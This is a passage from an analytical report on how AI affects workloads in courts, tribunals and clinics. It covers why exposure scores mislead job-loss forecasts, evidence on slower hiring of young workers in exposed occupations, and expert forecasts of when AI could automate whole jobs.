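Shah and Levy call their study descriptive because everyone got access to AI at once, leaving no comparison group. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, come closer to a causal estimate by using prisoners' petitions in the same districts as a comparison. Compared with 2022, self-representation among everyone else, relative to prisoners, barely changed in 2023 but was 1.5 percentage points higher in 2024 and 6.6 points higher in 2025. Removing an earlier trend lowers the 2025 figure to 5.7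 points. The researchers work for a company that tests AI on legal tasks, but they used public court records.

The difference between types of case also suggests that AI is a cause, since easier drafting would matter most where plaintiffs have to write a lot. In civil rights suits, which require a long complaint, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38%. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, which bar lawyers and use a one-page form.

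Other causes could also explain some of the increase in plaintiffs without lawyers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* blames growing household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025. Debt is the less convincing explanation, because creditors sue people who fall behind, which would add defendants without lawyers. Shah and Levy found that such defendants became slightly less common, while plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167. The retreat from enforcement could lead people to bring their own civil rights suits, and it came in the year of the largest jump. Comparing these plaintiffs with prisoners does not rule it out, since the retreat would affect prisoners less.

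The evidence from the complaints is also incomplete. Shah and Levy ran a sample through a detector, which flagged AI text in 1% of complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026. But the increase over the old average made up 44% of all self-represented cases in 2025. The detector may miss text that people edited, some people may have asked AI for advice and written the complaint themselves, or much of the increase may have another cause. AI probably explains a good part of it, but no study has shown how many of these cases people would have filed without AI, as Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

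It is also hard to tell how many of the new cases are sound. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI drafting, compared with 53.6% of similar complaints without them. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law but won no more often. They came disproportionately from people filing for the first time in the sample, so they were not just the work of a few habitual litigants. A person with a good claim can still plead it badly, so a dismissal does not prove that the grievance was worthless. Shah and Levy found little change in the outcomes of self-represented cases overall.

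Lawyers do not seem to have lost work. Zhang and colleagues report that cases with lawyers on both sides rose by 21% between 2022 and 2025, but remained 3% below their 2019 level. Many of the new plaintiffs probably would not have hired a lawyer anyway.

The courts have more cases and more to do for each one. By mid-2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other events) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. Together with the growth in cases, that raised total entries per court by 158%, though some entries take a judge much longer than others. Yet Shah and Levy found that cases have so far taken about as long to finish as before the pandemic. It is unclear whether judges and clerks are working longer hours or giving each filing less attention.

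### Dismissal claims in Australia

Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has had more trouble keeping up. It used to receive just over 30,000 applications a year, according to the law firm Gadens. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,075 applications in the year to June 2025 and 44,039 in the next ten months. The Commission expects its workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years.

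*Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports the Commission's preliminary finding that 40% to 50% of people bringing dismissal claims use AI to prepare them. AI did not necessarily cause all of those claims, because some of these people might have applied without it. If the workload is 70% higher than before, the additional work is about 41% of the total. Assuming that other applicants use AI as much as dismissed workers do, AI could account for all of the additional work only if almost none of the people who used it would have applied otherwise. That is implausible, since many people now use AI for any formal letter. The Commission also cites major cases about pay and working conditions and a shift from collective to individual disputes as reasons for the increase.

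The Commission reports that these pressures are affecting its ability to resolve disputes on time, but gives no waiting times in its statement. According to an email on the website of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the work is growing while resources are decreasing, so any delays could not be attributed to AI alone. Some of the extra work continues in the courts. The law firm HFW reports that cases of this kind in Australia's Federal Court were 128% above their three-year average.

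### Who gets shut out

An overloaded institution can charge a fee to make requests more expensive again. In the earlier example, a $405 fee would raise the cost of filing with AI to $905. The worker with the $2,000 claim would still file, and the one with the $600 claim would not. But if the worker with the $2,000 claim doesn't have $405, she can't file, and her need stays as hidden as it was before. Waivers for poor applicants would help, though somebody has to check who qualifies. Some clinics charge for messages, which raises the same problem for patients.

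Forms can slow requests down or make them easier to process. Bavafa suggests that busy clinics have patients answer detailed questions before sending a message, according to the Wisconsin School of Business. The answers could save the doctor time. But a long form may deter the wrong people, because AI can fill it in quickly while a person who struggles with writing gives up. The Fair Work Commission plans to drop its paper forms for dismissal claims and move almost all applicants to its website, which about 73% already use. Those who cannot use it will have to ask for an exception.

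AI can also sort requests before a person sees them. The Commission is considering a voice agent that would answer its helpline and redirect callers who need a different service. Staff would have more time for the remaining callers, but someone who cannot explain their problem clearly might never reach a person. In a separate pilot, staff try to contact both sides within 14 days and settle the dispute informally. Early results suggest that this can end many cases quickly. However, it takes staff time at the start, and a worker without a lawyer may give up a good claim under pressure to settle.

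Hiring more people shuts nobody out, but it costs money. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships. In its internal review, the Commission is looking for savings, including through "natural attrition", which means not replacing some of the people who leave. Its staff could therefore shrink while the number of people asking for help keeps growing.

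## What this means for forecasts of job loss

Most well-known forecasts of job loss start from tasks, but a forecast for Australia's Fair Work Commission would also need to account for the number of claims it receives and its budget. The Commission is receiving far more claims but may not replace all the staff who leave.

### How exposure measures work

*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, gave an influential early version of this measure. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could entirely take over each of 70 occupations. An algorithm learned from these judgments which characteristics of a job, such as the need to persuade people, made automation less likely, then scored 702 occupations. The scores put 47% of US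 employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate, though many readers took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues scored individual tasks. They counted a task as exposed if a large language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

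Newer measures count what people do with AI. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on records of conversations with the chatbot Claude. The index avoids guesswork about what AI could do, but it covers only one company's users. It also can't show whether a conversation saved an hour of paid work or produced work that nobody would otherwise have done.

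Neither kind of measure is a forecast of job loss. Suppose 40% of an occupation's hours go to exposed tasks. If AI halves the time they take, it saves 20% of all hours. If workers use AI only a third of the time, as doctors did in the UCLA trial of AI scribes, it saves less than 7%. The employer must then decide how much service to provide with the hours that remain.

### Correcting a forecast for demand

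The simplest correction multiplies the hours each service takes by the number of services:

> workers needed = workers now × (1 − share of hours saved) × (1 + growth in services)

In an occupation of 100,000 people who each keep working the same hours, employers need 80,000 if AI saves 20% of the hours and the volume of service stays fixed. If clients want 25% more service and somebody funds it, employers need 100,000 again. But if AI saves 50% of the hours, they need only 62,500, even with the same extra demand.

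Now suppose that people want 25% more service, but a government pays for it and caps spending at today's level. If staff make up 60% of the cost and the AI is free, saving 20% of the hours makes each service 12% cheaper. The same budget then buys 13.6% more services, which takes about 90,900 workers. To fund everything people want, the government would have to spend 10% more. If it instead cuts the budget by 12%, the number of services stays the same and the number of workers falls to 80,000.

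| Hours saved | Demand and funding | Change in services | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Volume fixed | None | 80,000 |
| 20% | 25% more wanted, spending capped | +13.6% | about 90,900 |
| 20% | 25% more wanted and funded | +25% | 100,000 |
| 50% | 25% more wanted and funded | +25% | 62,500 |

The cap makes no difference in the last row. With half the hours saved, the old budget could buy 43% more services, but people want only 25% more.

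A forecast based only on what cash machines could do would have predicted 65 urban bank teller jobs in 2004 for every 100 in 1988. About 93 remained because banks opened more branches. When Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, he likewise considered what AI could do but ignored how many more scans doctors would order.

When customers pay for a service themselves, its growth depends on the price elasticity of demand. In an overloaded public service, growth depends more on the backlog and the budget. In both cases, a job's exposure to AI helps a forecaster estimate only the hours saved.

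### Expert and inexpert tasks

The formula treats every saved hour alike, but which tasks AI takes over also affects who can do the job and what it pays. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two kinds of clerk whose work looked equally easy to computerize 40 years ago:

| Occupation | What computers took over | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic, the less expert part | +39% | −32% |
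| Inventory clerks | Tracking and price calculations, the more expert part | −13% | +175% |

The remaining work was harder for accounting clerks, so fewer people qualified for it, and easier for inventory clerks, so more did.

Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise a task required by how specialized the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. Separately from expertise, a drop in the number of tasks lowered both wages and employment.

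Changes in who qualifies can't fully explain what happened to inventory clerks. If nothing else had changed, a 13% fall in pay would have had to lead employers to hire almost three times as many of them, which is implausible. The growth of online shopping must also have increased the need for warehouse staff. A forecaster therefore has to estimate demand even where the expertise framework gives a clear prediction.

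In medicine, the framework separates two uses of AI that an exposure score would add together. An AI scribe takes over an inexpert task, but it hardly changes who qualifies as a doctor, because doctors still need a medical license. AI that diagnoses illness takes over an expert task. Autor and Thompson expect that it could lower doctors' pay and let nurse practitioners and physician assistants do more, if the law allows them to. Patients might then wait less, even if no doctor saved any time, because many more people could treat them.

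### Employment in exposed occupations

The most cited evidence of losses comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for many US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after accounting for shocks to individual firms. In the August 2026 revision, which runs through June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

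A relative gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of these jobs have gone. If employment of less exposed young workers had grown by 10%, employment of more exposed young workers would be down by about 11%.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, about 5,000 leave each year, and employers normally replace them all. If employers hire only 3,000 one year, total employment falls by 2%, which is easy to miss, but openings for newcomers fall by 40%.

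Other US data suggest slower hiring. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people took longer to find work, not because they were losing jobs faster. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

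Slow hiring is also hard to see in some government data. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim, so this kind of tracker detects layoffs better than it detects jobs that employers never filled.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to test whether AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates, and found no evidence that it had. Their unemployment rate did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two points to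 the rate but did not change the result.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a restaurant counts as employed. If a fifth of graduates had the most exposed degrees and their employment rate fell by 5 percentage points, the average would fall by 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss.

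AI may not be the main cause of the gap among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that the gap persists when technology firms are excluded and after controls for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

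Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, find lower pay and no effect on employment. They report that real wage growth in the occupations that use Claude most fell by 6.7% after 2023. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the estimate seems to refer to the level of pay rather than its growth. Their estimate for service workers is a 24.3% drop, which is hard to believe when none of them seem to have lost their jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* finds a change in employment but not in base pay, and the Danish payroll study found no change in either up to the end of 2024.

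The results for young workers also fit poorly with Autor and Thompson's prediction that AI will take over the expert part of a junior software engineer's job, which should lower pay and might raise employment. So far, young workers in exposed occupations have had lower employment and stable pay. Employers may be slower to cut pay than to stop hiring, or they may need less junior work at any wage.

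Slower hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI is fairly well established, but the evidence that AI caused most of the slowdown is weaker. None of these studies separates overloaded jobs from others. In the ADP data, employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mainly complements workers. One would expect roughly the same for doctors who use AI scribes, but not for the people who used to type their notes.

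### Projections that count saved time as staff

Official projections start from employment in each occupation and allow for growth in demand, which exposure scores leave out. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which makes these projections, now also publishes exposure ratings in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), but a high exposure category is not a projection of job loss.

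The weakness of the bureau's projections is its assumption that technology will change the economy no faster than before. It projects that employment of medical transcriptionists will fall by 4.9% over ten years. That looks small compared with the change at the University of Wisconsin, where the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, who do similar work, fell by 86%. Wisconsin is only one health system, but the projection barely allows for that kind of change.

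Health planners can make the opposite mistake and count every hour that AI might save as extra staff. In the study of five academic health systems, AI scribes saved 16 minutes of note-writing per eight hours of appointments, or 3.3%, but visits rose by only 1.7%. A planner with 1,000 doctors might count the time saved as 33 more doctors, although the extra visits equal the output of 17.

Assumptions about productivity matter even more over long periods. England's *NHS Long Term Workforce Plan* (2023) assumed that labor productivity would rise by 1.5% to 2% a year, partly because technology would reduce paperwork. Over 15 years, that compounds to 25% to 35% more care per worker. An AI scribe that raises visits by 1.7% would supply about one year of that growth, and the NHS would need another gain of that size every year after.

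Planners could also be overlooking better retention. If less exhausting work lowered the share of doctors who leave each year from 5% to 4.5%, about 20 more of every 1,000 would still be there after five years, slightly more than the 17 gained through extra visits. This is only a possibility, because the scribe trials did not measure resignations. Planners who use the saved time to book more patients should not also assume that doctors will feel enough relief to stay.

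### Will new wants keep people employed?

Optimists argue that people always find more work to do for each other. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls the fear of mass unemployment a form of the *lump-of-labor fallacy*, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Farming fell from about a third of US employment in the early 20th century to 2% by 2017. The workers moved into factories, shops, hospitals and offices, many of them into jobs that didn't exist in 1900. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but most economists would accept the history.

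Economics writer Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion that the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs is near its record high, and that there are about as many translators as in 2022, although AI now translates very well. In a Census Bureau survey, 10% of the firms using AI said AI had done a task an employee used to do, while 11% said it had introduced a task nobody had been doing. Some firms in the second group may have been catching up on neglected work. Smith also cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI has created about a million American jobs, far more than the roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers have attributed to it.

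Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of those million jobs come from building data centers, so they depend on a construction boom and mostly suit electricians and engineers. Noahpinion also cites research showing that firms that adopt more AI tend to hire more people, but those firms may be taking customers from competitors. If an adopter grows from 100 workers to 110 while a rival shrinks from 100 to 70, a study of adopters would find job growth in an industry that had lost 20 jobs.

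The farming example also shows that an occupation can shrink even when the labor market is healthy. US farms nearly tripled their output with a far smaller share of the workforce. Andreessen Horowitz similarly counts about a million bookkeeping jobs lost and 1.5 million financial analyst jobs gained, which raised employment overall but did not necessarily help bookkeepers. One reader replied that such transitions took 20 to 50 years. The firm concedes in a footnote that demand for some things has a limit, since few households want a third car.

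Demand also has to grow much faster as AI takes over more of a job:

| Hours saved per service | Growth in services needed to keep every job |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 95% | 1,900% |
| 100% | No amount is enough |

An overloaded service might well double its output if somebody paid for it, but few could grow twentyfold. When AI does the whole job, it also does the work that was left undone. If software could handle a tenant's dispute from start to finish, it could help with the 1.4 million problems a year that legal aid offices now turn away or cannot fully resolve, without anyone hiring a lawyer.

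People could still move to other work, as farmers did, unless AI can do that work better and more cheaply too. In that case, human labor would have almost no market value, no matter how many wants remained unmet. Autor and Thompson take this possibility seriously, pointing out that teams of people and computers briefly played better chess than computers alone, until the people stopped adding anything.

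Noahpinion predicts that people will always have jobs keeping AI agents on track, because more independent agents are harder to rely on. Some of these jobs will probably exist for a long time, especially where the law requires a person to sign. But checking does not have to grow as fast as the work. At the software company that told staff to double their output with AI, people ended up reviewing a smaller share of the code changes.

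New wants have kept total employment high through every earlier wave of automation, and there is no good evidence yet that AI has changed this. But new wants protect a particular occupation only while people still do a substantial part of each service it provides. How long that lasts depends on how quickly AI improves.

### Dates for full automation

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a skilled person. On its original set of tasks, the length of the tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving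 exponentially. The gains are clearest on coding and other tasks whose answers are easy to check.

The growth rate of the task lengths AI can handle is better established than the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

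AI has made less progress on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Task lengths are much shorter in everyday work too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If task lengths double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

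Task length is not the main obstacle to automating many overloaded jobs. A visit to the doctor takes 20 minutes, well within the time AI can work unaided. But the doctor must examine the patient, notice what the patient leaves out and take responsibility for the decision, and METR's software tasks do not test most of that.

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be able to do everything. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

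Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up AI research many times over without much more computing power or new data. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and that most of AI's remaining weaknesses would then disappear quickly. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect such a large speedup, but Erdil's forecast seems to have moved earlier. In a previous interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years.

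In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. This forecast does not mean that today's models can do most people's jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) rejects the view that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Patel has long argued that models are less productive because they do not learn on the job as people do.

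None of these dates is a forecast of when hospitals will stop employing doctors. Laws on who may practice, liability and patients' preferences could delay that even after AI can do the work. But these barriers could also change faster than usual if AI were clearly better and patients still waited months to see a human doctor.

The uncertainty matters more for long-term decisions. A hospital planning next year's staff can mostly ignore full automation, but a student who starts six years of training in 2027 will finish in 2033, only seven years before Erdil's median, the later of these forecasts. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040.

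### What to estimate for each occupation

A forecaster can replace the single exposure score with separate estimates, most of which researchers could measure now:

| Quantity | How to estimate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per service, after checking | Time the whole service with and without AI | Timing only the task that AI speeds up |
| Share of services in which workers use AI | Software logs | Assuming that everyone uses it every time |
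| Extra time given to each client | Observation, appointment lengths | Treating it as wasted |
| Growth in services that somebody will fund | Waiting lists, response to prices, budgets | Counting every unmet need as demand |
| New requests from clients who use AI | Applications and messages per client | Assuming that only the professional's AI matters |
| Change in hours worked per person | Payroll and after-hours records | Ignoring unpaid overtime |
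| Expertise the remaining tasks require | Compare the job before and after AI | Forecasting jobs but not pay |
| Normal departures and hiring | Personnel records | Looking only for layoffs |
| Date by which AI could do the whole job, and be allowed to | Tests on real cases, licensing and liability rules | Extending today's partial savings indefinitely |

The first six fit into a fuller version of the earlier formula. Take the occupation of 100,000 in which AI could save 20% of the hours. Suppose workers use it in 60% of services, so the saving is 12%. They give half of that back to clients as longer appointments, which leaves 6%. Funded demand, including new requests, grows by 5%, and each person works 2% fewer hours. Employers then need:

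> 100,000 × 0.94 × 1.05 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 100,700 workers

If appointments, working hours and demand all stay as they were, employers need 88,000 workers. Both cases involve the same AI, used equally often, so the difference of nearly 13,000 jobs comes from decisions about appointments, working hours and funding.

The last row of the table needs separate treatment. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the occupation will have 90,000 workers in 2035 and a 20% chance that AI will do the whole job and leave 10,000. The average is 74,000, which the forecaster does not expect in either case. Publishing both figures with their probabilities would be more useful, because the second outcome poses different risks to a student choosing a career than to a hospital filling a vacancy.
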